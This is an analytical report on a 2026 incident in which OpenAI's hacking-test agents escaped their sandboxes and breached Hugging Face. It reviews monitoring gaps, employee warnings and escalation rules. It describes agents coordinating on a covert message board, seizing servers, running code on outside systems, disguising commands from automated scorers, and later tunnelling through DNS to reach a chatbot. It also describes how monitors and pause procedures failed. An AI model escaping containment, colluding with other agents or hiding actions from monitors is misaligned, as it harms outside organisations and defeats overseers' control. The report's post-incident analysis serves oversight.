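Another small sign came before the restart. At 12:56 on 6 July, there were three failed attempts, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. OpenAI includes them in its timeline but doesn't say that anyone noticed them at the time.

### 8–13 July: the breach

The rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for less than 47 hours. They got out at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board that worked differently. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines on which their sandboxes ran. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly and, when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, went out through the package server instead. A blocked connection from a test machine is a useful clue for a security team, but OpenAI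 doesn't say whether this one set off an alert.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings, including credentials, in response to a file an agent had uploaded. At 16:07 the agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

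They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system, and copied some private test data. Along the way, they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used a customer's account on another service, which OpenAI hasn't named.

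Nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion, so there is no decision from those days to judge. Hugging Face detected and contained it by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). OpenAI didn't find out for about a week, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and she concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters in July that OpenAI missed the hack while it was happening, and the company's report supports their account.

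### 16–20 July: the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't know which model the agents used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI could have searched its own records for connections to Hugging Face that day. Someone who knew about the sightings in May, the scan in June and the compromise in July would have had good reason to, since the company was running an unusually large number of agents trained to break into computer systems. But that knowledge was spread across several teams. Someone who had only read Hugging Face's announcement could have thought the attacker was any criminal group with a capable model.

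Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 on 19 July, shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, the company's monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of one of the machines the test environment ran on.

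On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible, and responders blocked all runs of ExploitGym. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

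### What the tests ran without

OpenAI ran the July tests without several of its product safeguards, which differ a good deal in how much they could have helped. When it later tried its classifiers on ExploitGym, they flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This result is not very informative, because the classifiers would also have blocked the assigned task.

Auto-review, in which another model checks risky steps before the agent takes them, is more relevant because it can distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on something else. OpenAI ran it on sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company calls these experiments preliminary and hasn't said how many sessions it tested.

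The shared Artifactory server was another weakness. OpenAI put the agents in separate sandboxes, intending them to work in isolation. But METR notes that Artifactory isn't built to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see one another fetching packages even before they began to communicate. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but its tests evidently didn't cover what many capable agents might do with a shared service.

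The lack of chain-of-thought monitoring is the hardest omission to justify. Unlike a classifier that blocks requests, a monitor that only reads what an agent writes and does can't lower the agent's score. Before the incident, OpenAI was using such monitors on most of its employees' coding agents and on many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, but not on these evaluations. Adding them would mainly have required more computing power.

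### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It doesn't say which activity this was, or whether it dates the breach from when Hugging Face's server first leaked credentials or from when the agents first ran commands there. The times in its technical report allow a rough check of the claim using either starting point.

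| What a monitor might have caught (UTC) | Hours before the first leak of credentials | Hours before the first commands |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | 77 | 88 |
| New message board, 8 July, 16:01 | 61 | 72 |
| Agents run code in the Modal customer's application, 9 July, 08:30 | 44 | 56 |
| Agents share Hugging Face credentials, 10 July, 09:41 | 19 | 30 |

A monitor could have missed both the internet access and the new message board and still have paged someone more than a day before the breach, if it had caught the attack on the Modal customer. That lead time becomes doubtful only if the monitor caught nothing until agents shared the credentials, because it then depends on how a breach is defined. A day would have been long enough to act, since on 19 July responders stopped the runs five and a half hours after the alert.

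The agents' written reasoning gives the claim further support. They were remarkably open about what they were doing. METR quotes one that found the board and wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and other agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. A monitor would also have had many chances. More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose that a poor monitor had only a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and that these chances were independent. It would have flagged at least one of them with probability

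1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The chances wouldn't be independent, since many of the agents ran on the same model and wrote in similar ways, so a monitor with a blind spot could miss all of them. But OpenAI didn't need an especially good monitor here.

Retrospective tests tend to make a detector look better than it is, though. OpenAI says that during its investigation it improved its monitor's *recall*, the share of real cases it catches, on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the monitor it now uses includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same case it used to improve it, and the result would be weak evidence of how the monitor would do with a different kind of incident. The test also doesn't show how the monitor OpenAI had in July would have done, which we'd need to know to judge how much difference leaving it off made.

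The message board began in training runs. OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier training runs at the time, but it hasn't said whether it was monitoring these. If it was, either the older monitor failed to flag weeks of messages between agents, or it flagged them and nobody acted.

OpenAI also hasn't published the monitor's false alarm rate. Testing a detector on sessions from a known incident shows how many bad sessions it catches, but not how often it raises false alarms. Hacking tests are hard to monitor because every agent is trying to break into something. If 30,000 agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of them, staff would get 150 false alerts and might not look closely at a real one. Both numbers are invented, though METR's "tens of thousands" makes the first a reasonable guess.

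It's also unclear how far a monitor could trust the records it read. The agents tried to disguise their actions because they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts. METR found that they had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, for instance by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR's remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report, and no other outside organisation has published a check of this one. METR and OpenAI may both be right, if METR was working from a different version of the records. Either way, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had a good chance of finding the plan to disguise a command, even where it couldn't read the command itself.

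A page also doesn't stop a run by itself. On 27 June, the responders got an alert, understood what the agents were doing and let them carry on. OpenAI's claim is probably true, but it covers only paging the security team, not preventing the breach. OpenAI has since written stricter rules on when staff must pause a run, and those may matter more than the monitor.

### Negligent or unprecedented

Jake Williams, a security specialist on the faculty of the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, called OpenAI's failure "nothing short of negligence". After the compromise of the package server, he said, the security team knew that agents were exploiting the server and were likely to go after it again, but didn't add the monitoring that would have detected the next attempt. His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit appreciated that OpenAI had published the details, but thought they made the company look worse.

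OpenAI has called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" since its first statement in July. Its technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assigned work. "Unprecedented" is a fair description, at least of the outcome. OpenAI says it knows of no earlier case in which a group of AI agents attacked anyone without authorisation, and hardly anyone would have predicted this one in detail.

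But by 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents use a message board, reach the internet, scan the network and take over a server. Williams's charge requires only that they should have expected the agents might try the server again. OpenAI's best reply is that it fixed the flaw it knew about and that the agents escaped through another one, which nobody had known about. That would be a good answer to a charge of careless repairs, but not to a charge of failing to watch the server, because people watch a server in case it has flaws they don't know about.

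OpenAI has conceded part of this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It went further in the accompanying post, published the same day, writing that they "should have", which comes close to accepting fault. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident. Oddly, the post doesn't mention the alert of 27 June, which is the best example of these weaknesses.

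Some of the coverage went further than either version. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, equates responding earlier with preventing the breach. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* does the same in its headline and first sentence, though it also quotes OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI hasn't said that it would have prevented the breach, and the advice of 27 June shows why responding earlier wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

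Hindsight makes the case against OpenAI look stronger than it was at the time, because the technical report shows readers only the few warning signs that turned out to matter. The company hasn't published how many alerts its on-call staff handled between May and July, or how many of those came from hacking tests and proved harmless. If scans like the one on 27 June happened every week, the decision to let the run continue is easier to excuse. The response to the administrator-level takeover of a shared server on 5 July is much harder to excuse. Such a takeover is serious at any company, and the leaders had two days to think about it before testing resumed.

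Williams was using "negligence" as a professional criticism. In court, a claimant would generally have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. Causation could be difficult to prove, since staff who received another alert might have let it pass as they did in June. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, given what its staff saw before 7 July and the emails two employees had reportedly sent executives months earlier about the poor monitoring of models under test.

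## What employees and outside researchers say they warned about

The two employees' emails to executives are the best supported of the warnings that people inside OpenAI say they gave before the Hugging Face breach. Frenkel and colleagues described the emails in The New York Times on 29 September 2026. In early November, Reuters reported a longer history of complaints, most of them about a different danger, the theft of OpenAI's secrets. Both accounts came out after the breach, when anyone who had worried about security at the company had a reason to say so.

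### Monitoring of models under test

The two employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full Times account, which the Indian newspaper DT Next carried, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company then added no new security measures.

Unlike the sightings of the message board in May and June, the two employees' emails reached top executives, who gave a reason for carrying on. The Times wrote that the executives ignored the employees, but "overruled" would be more accurate. A better system for passing on warnings wouldn't have helped much here.

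The reporters saw emails in which the employees raised the concern, which is better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation. But the newspaper didn't publish the emails or say exactly when they were sent or which executives received them. Whoever shows emails to a reporter also chooses which ones to show. It is unclear whether the reporters saw the executives' reply or only heard about it. Only the employees say that nothing changed afterwards, and they spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss sensitive matters.

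OpenAI has admitted that it ran the July tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, which was the most important point still unconfirmed. The employees were right about the practice, regardless of the exact wording of their emails.

They probably weren't writing about the model that did most of the damage, though. If "months before" means at least two, they wrote no later than early May, and that model, a research prototype, seems to have begun training on 11 June. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so a release date can't have been a direct reason to leave it unmonitored. But pressure to release other models on time may have shaped the testing routine used on it.

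OpenAI had already raised the possibility of an escape in its own Preparedness Framework, and the employees were asking their superiors to take it seriously. Their request required significant computing power, though, and an executive in the spring of 2026 could have thought the risk remote.

Employees also told the Times that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing. In other messages the reporters saw, staff asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said that managers dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. They also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security.

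Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes any security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues, and recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices. He did not dispute the emails in the parts of his reply that the Times printed. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to be careful with the newspaper's framing, but hardly a reason to think its reporters invented the emails.

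### Sandboxes

Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes and other internal tools. In the version that The Indian Express carried, they said that untested changes could leave the tools vulnerable to attack by outsiders. This warning only partly matches the July incident, because those agents were already inside their sandbox and escaped through a server connected to it.

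A review focused on outsiders might still have helped. Someone tracing every connection between the sandbox and the internet would have found the package server and the login that all the agents shared. But such a review probably wouldn't have found the still-unknown flaws in the server's software.

Reuters also doesn't report that the three people raised the matter with anyone before July. Employees had complained to top leaders and the board about access to information, but the three people only described how the company handled sandboxes. By November it was widely known that a sandbox at OpenAI had failed, so calling the reviews lax took no foresight. Their testimony is therefore poor evidence that anyone gave a warning, though it is decent evidence about the company's practice, particularly since OpenAI replied only that it now reviews its tools regularly.

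The Financial Times reported that earlier tests had shown models escaping. That would fit the July failure much better, since the danger came from the models themselves and somebody at OpenAI reportedly heard about it in advance.

### Theft of secrets

The oldest complaints are about who could see what inside OpenAI. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They thought the controls were so weak that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. After meetings with leaders, some employees believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

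Wide access to the main code store was part of the problem. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, its messaging system. The code store's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. One of the five people agreed with OpenAI that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

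Leopold Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", presumably because he thought China could take whatever OpenAI discovered. The memo can be hard to classify as a warning because he shared it with board members only after an outsider had hacked the company, so for them it was partly an explanation of what had just happened. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident* reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its models.

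OpenAI told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, who learned of it from the Times 15 months later (Fortune, 2024). Employees had voiced concerns about the hack, according to GZERO Media's *oh btw openai got hacked and didnt tell us*. Outsiders couldn't evaluate those concerns while the hack was secret.

In October 2026, in a case that matched fears about insiders, prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters. Several former employees said the news didn't surprise them, but that is easy to say after the fact and doesn't count as a prediction.

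The complaints about theft concerned spies or thieves getting into OpenAI, whereas in the Hugging Face breach OpenAI's own agents got out and took another company's secrets. The Reuters account is good evidence that staff had worried about security for years, but it doesn't show that they foresaw the breach.

The accounts do describe a common motive. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which is close to what the executives reportedly told the two employees. Because DePue signed his name, readers can weigh his knowledge and possible grievances. Reuters knows who the five unnamed people are, but its readers can't assess them in the same way, or tell how many of them saw the same events or heard about them from one another.

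OpenAI's spokeswoman Elana Widmann answered that the company is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed a programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI had taken some steps before the summer, such as bringing in Stuckey in October 2024. But the largest reported change came in August 2026, after the breach, when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work under Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive.

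Brockman was more forthcoming about the results. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* quoted him as saying, "We found a number of serious issues and we fixed them." A company gains little by admitting this, so the remark is more credible than a general assurance. It doesn't establish that these were the issues employees had complained about, but it makes their complaints hard to dismiss as the usual grumbling.

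There is also a case for the openness that employees criticised. AI research grew out of universities, and labs use a relaxed culture to attract researchers and help them share ideas. Restricting access to stop spies could also make accidents harder to spot, because one team might not see another's alerts. In July, the information that might have connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face was already spread across several teams.

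### Break-ins as warnings

Outside researchers can demonstrate a weakness, which a worried employee usually can't. Three researchers at Hacktron did this on 25 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. They used a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to vetted security practitioners. It failed to produce a working exploit at first, but Anthropic released a newer model during the attempt, and the researchers had a working exploit by the next day. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they spent less than $3,000 on AI.

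The researchers got in through OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, and from there reached employees' ChatGPT accounts and the main code store. An ordinary employee's account was enough, which confirmed the old complaint about wide internal access. OpenAI said its review had found only "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive information about private code. But the researchers say they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data, so their restraint limited the reads more than the company's defences did.

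The Times put Hacktron among the researchers whose findings OpenAI "initially disregarded". That doesn't fit the timeline Hacktron's own researchers published. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) wrote that OpenAI confirmed a fix roughly 14 hours after their first report, and they thanked the company for its speed. But the conversation went badly. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, and later apologised.

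OpenAI had some reason to be annoyed. Its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, explicitly excluded the forum, and a company can't really give strangers permission to attack its supplier. But the flaw on OpenAI's side mattered because someone who controlled the forum could use it to reach employees' accounts. A researcher who kept strictly to the rules might have missed the danger or struggled to prove it.

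In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies the security of Apple computers, found that a malicious program already on a Mac could take over the ChatGPT app and read the user's whole chat history. Wardle called the flaw "insanely trivial" to exploit, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026). He told the Times that his report made no progress in the bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, all of whom were responsive.

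Pusateri's statement that OpenAI acted immediately on outsiders' reports is therefore true of Hacktron's report but, by Wardle's account, not of his. Hacktron's researchers had used the official form and also messaged friends at OpenAI. Researchers without friends there may wait longer, and outsiders can't see how many are waiting.

The flaw Wardle found was less serious than Hacktron's, because an attacker first had to get malware onto the victim's computer. Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) found no confirmed victims. But this was the second time an outsider had found chat logs exposed in the same app. In July 2024, an engineer pointed out that the app stored conversations unencrypted, and OpenAI fixed that too.

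Payments vary a good deal. Parameter Labs, another research group, received $5,000 for a way to steal private data from ChatGPT users who opened a shared link. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) called the payment "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

| Who reported it | What the flaw exposed | How the company responded | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron, July | OpenAI employees' accounts and internal code | Fixed its side in about 14 hours; criticised the researchers, then apologised | $6,500 |
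| Objective-See, September | A user's chat history, if the Mac already had malware | Fixed after Wardle contacted people he knew | $500 |
| Parameter Labs, published in October | Private data of users who opened a shared link | Fixed | $5,000 |
| Cathedral, October | Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages | Cut off access; accused Cathedral of breaking the rules | Unclear |

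All four reports came after the Hugging Face breach and none concerned test environments, so they can't be warnings that OpenAI missed before July. But Hacktron's report was a fairly direct warning to all other labs about the ordinary business software around their models.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a security company only months old, told Anthropic in early October that it had accessed the lab's internal data and messages. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company's researchers had tried for several days without success before AI agents got in within 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in third-party business software to reach salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

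Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said customer conversations, source code and model weights were safe. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic took the affected services offline until their makers confirmed they were fixed. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

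Both companies have a lot of money at stake. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the American government, so a frightening report is good advertising, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The most useful judgment comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings at The Washington Post's request. He considered the discovery serious and thought Anthropic could have handled the risk from outside software much better.

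Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access "the same day". It isn't clear whether this means the day of the flag or the day of the report. If it means the day of the report, Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's in June, when activity continued after a monitor had flagged it.

Cathedral's break-in and the best-known recent resignation from Anthropic provide little information about how the company tests its models. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September over concerns that neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He feared that AI systems able to improve themselves would escape human control.

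Infobae linked Coxon's warning to Cathedral's break-in because he had written that the project shouldn't start from a private company's Slack. But in the fuller text of his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he was arguing about who has the right to take such a gamble, not whether hackers could read the messages.

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them well and raced ahead because they expected nobody else to be responsible. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but believed competition would force compromises on safety. He did research on training models, so his account is better evidence about attitudes than about monitoring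 or sandboxes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that the breakouts were "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, because of very bad security and sloppy training. He said the other companies weren't much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests.

### How much a complaint predicts

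After an incident, reporters look for people who predicted it. Employees whose worries didn't come true have no reason to call a newspaper, so the public hears mainly about complaints that preceded an incident, which can be misleading.

In a hypothetical study of ten labs over five years, 20 of the 200 quarters have an incident and 180 are quiet. General complaints, such as "we don't take security seriously", precede 90 per cent of the incidents but also occur in 60 per cent of the quiet quarters. Specific warnings, which identify a flaw in a particular test or system, precede only 50 per cent of the incidents but occur in 5 per cent of the quiet quarters.

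If *h* is the share of incidents that a warning precedes and *f* is the share of quiet quarters in which it also occurs, then the chance of an incident after a warning is

P(incident | warning) = 0.10*h* / (0.10*h* + 0.90*f*)

This is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent, for a general complaint and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53 per cent, for a specific warning.

| | Before the 20 incidents | In the 180 quiet quarters | Chance of an incident with the warning | Chance without it |
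|---|---|---|---|---|
| General complaint | 18 | 108 | 14% | 3% |
| Specific warning | 10 | 9 | 53% | 6% |

General complaints predict incidents far less well than specific warnings, even though they came before 18 of the 20 incidents and specific warnings came before only 10. General complaints were also present in 108 quarters without an incident, so a general complaint raises the chance of an incident only from 10 to 14 per cent. A reporter who interviews staff only after incidents misses those 108 quarters and may conclude that general complaints are the better predictor. The absence of general complaints is a little more informative, since a lab where nobody complains has only a 3 per cent chance of an incident.

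The complaints about theft at OpenAI went on for years. If someone made them every quarter, *h* and *f* would both be 100 per cent, and another complaint would leave the chance unchanged. Executives who had heard the same complaints since 2022 could reasonably have learned nothing about the coming quarter from hearing them again.

The two employees' emails were more specific because they concerned a particular activity and a missing safeguard. But 53 per cent is too high an estimate for them. Staff had reportedly been raising concerns about testing for months, so warnings like theirs may have been fairly common. If such warnings occurred in 20 per cent of quarters without an incident, rather than 5 per cent, the chance of an incident following one would be 22 per cent.

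However, some quarters counted as quiet may have had incidents that nobody noticed. OpenAI's later review found cases of unauthorised internet access that had been missed at the time. If four of the nine specific warnings in "quiet" quarters had preceded unnoticed incidents, 14 of the 19 would have been right, or 74 per cent. A lab that monitors its tests poorly will tend to count good warnings, including those about poor monitoring, as false alarms.

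A warning can also be correct without predicting anything. The two employees were describing how OpenAI tested its models at the time, and an executive could have checked by asking which test runs had a monitor. A fix can be worth making even when an incident is unlikely. If an incident has a 14 per cent chance of happening and would cost $100 million, a fix that reliably prevents it is worth up to $14 million. These dollar figures are also invented, but the 14 per cent chance in the table could still justify a good deal of monitoring.

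To replace the invented rates with real ones, a lab would have to record every warning on the day it arrives, including what the person said would go wrong, and then follow up on the warnings after which nothing seemed to happen. Regular anonymous surveys of all staff would also help, because they would include people who never contact a reporter. OpenAI says it already has internal channels for reporting safety issues, so it presumably has some of these records.

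## Who hears a warning and who can stop the work

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives reached people with the power to act, but the executives decided not to. The staff who saw the agents' message board in May apparently never reached anyone with that power. *Escalation* means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. A lab needs a set procedure for this, because the engineer who notices something odd at the weekend usually isn't the person responsible if a model is delayed.

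A complete procedure has four parts. A trigger defines what counts as a warning, so that staff don't have to decide whether an odd event is worth mentioning. Staff report the warning to a named person, who has a deadline for considering it. Someone also has the right to stop the work without first persuading the people whose work it is. In June 2026, OpenAI had a monitoring tool and people on call, but it had no published deadline, and the staff on call only "advised" on whether the test should continue.

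### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI published new rules on 18 August and more detail eight days later. The rules rely on monitors that work in stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams at any hour.

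Some of this was already running in August, but OpenAI described much of the rest as under development.

| Part | On 27 June | Running in August | Still being built in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert from a network security tool | A page for the most severe findings by the monitors | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity |
| Recipient | On-call response staff | Safety, security and research teams | A fuller list of who must join the response to a misaligned model |
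| Deadline | None published | A goal of 30 minutes to send the alert, then 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | An automatic stop if nobody answers the page |
| Right to stop | Unclear; on-call staff advised against it | Paged staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't rule out a real problem | Rules on who may pause, isolate or restart; a tool to halt a whole type of test across the company |

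The biggest change is in the burden of proof. In June, someone who wanted to stop a run needed a reason. Under the August rule, a run can continue after a severe alert only if someone shows conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the alert is false.

The deadlines are less strict than they sound. The initial 30-minute window is a goal, and it starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be long after the activity begins. OpenAI also "expects" a pause but hasn't said what happens to a team that doesn't order one.

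Stopping a model can also be technically difficult. After the Hugging Face breach, staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. Six days later they found another saved version and shut it down too. A company-wide tool for halting tests would make the right to stop them more useful.

The plan also covers only warnings about what models do. These include misbehaviour that an employee notices, though with no published time limit for such cases. The two employees had complained about what the company was doing, and under the plan nobody would be paged if an employee emailed to say that the tests weren't being monitored.

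### The June alert under the August rules

On 27 June, staff traced a network scan to agents that were swapping messages through the package server, and the staff let the run continue. The August rules would probably have changed the outcome, partly because they might have produced an earlier alert.

The agents had obtained administrator rights on the server at 20:15 UTC the previous evening. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable to that model in scale, so the requirement would presumably have covered it. If the monitor had noticed the takeover immediately and staff had used both half-hours in full, they would have paused the run at 21:15. That would have been too late to stop the agents from creating their two administrator accounts, which existed by 20:37, but an hour and three-quarters before they downloaded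 the add-on that later let them run their own code on the server.

If the monitor had missed the takeover, the response would have depended on the network alert. That alert came from a different tool, and the 30-minute rule as published applies to the monitors that read reasoning, so someone would have had to decide that a scan was serious enough for the same treatment. Two behaviours on OpenAI's draft list, attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, fit what the responders found. Nobody had such a list in June, and OpenAI's was still unfinished in August.

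"False positive" is also open to interpretation. The agents had no permission to attack OpenAI's network, but a responder working on a weekend could easily have made the mistake of calling the alert false because the scan came from an approved hacking test. A better rule would require responders to check whether the agent had permission for the specific action, regardless of whether the alert came from a test.

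The August rules also included little about how a pause should end. Whoever paused the run on 27 June could have restarted it an hour later with the administrator accounts still on the server. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after taking the server offline, and the agents got out again within a day. The right to stop a run is of limited use if the team that wants the results can approve the restart by itself. OpenAI promised to clarify who decides on a restart, but it hadn't named a role.

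### The escape of 20 September

The new arrangements partly failed less than a month after OpenAI described them. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays the company's account. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried to reach other search engines and a public chatbot directly, but OpenAI's controls blocked it. It then found that the environment's DNS service, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites, could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to the chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, the agent sent 18 more, including four about how to get wider access to the web.

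No outside organisation seems to have been harmed, but the response was worrying. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That is five times the half-hour that OpenAI had allowed for a severe alert. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave this alert its highest severity rating, but it should have. The company's safety case for the training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, so an agent that had just reached it had crossed one of the run's most critical boundaries.

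The alert seems to have fired and reached the person meant to receive it, but the process for stopping the run failed. In August OpenAI had called fully automatic shutdown an eventual goal, yet by September the staff evidently expected some version of it to stop the run for them. Partial automation can be worse than none here, because a reviewer who believes the system will stop the run has less reason to stop it. A simple remedy is for the person who acknowledges the alert to check that the run has stopped, and to stop it if it hasn't.

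The response may still have been faster than in July, when five and a half hours passed between an alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The July delay is measured from the alert and the September delay from the acknowledgement, so the comparison could make the September response look faster than it was. The July agents had also done much more by the time anyone acted.

### The pause and the restart

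OpenAI then went further than its rules required. It permanently stopped the affected run, although the run's training already penalised this behaviour correctly, and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

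Training resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's figure for the length of the pause. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the day of the escape. If Condon is right that the decision to halt everything else came on 25 September, the wider pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI made good use of the short pause by setting teams of its own agents to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before restarting. It also said it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out harder escapes, and very little of what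 the agents did in the Hugging Face attack was trivial.

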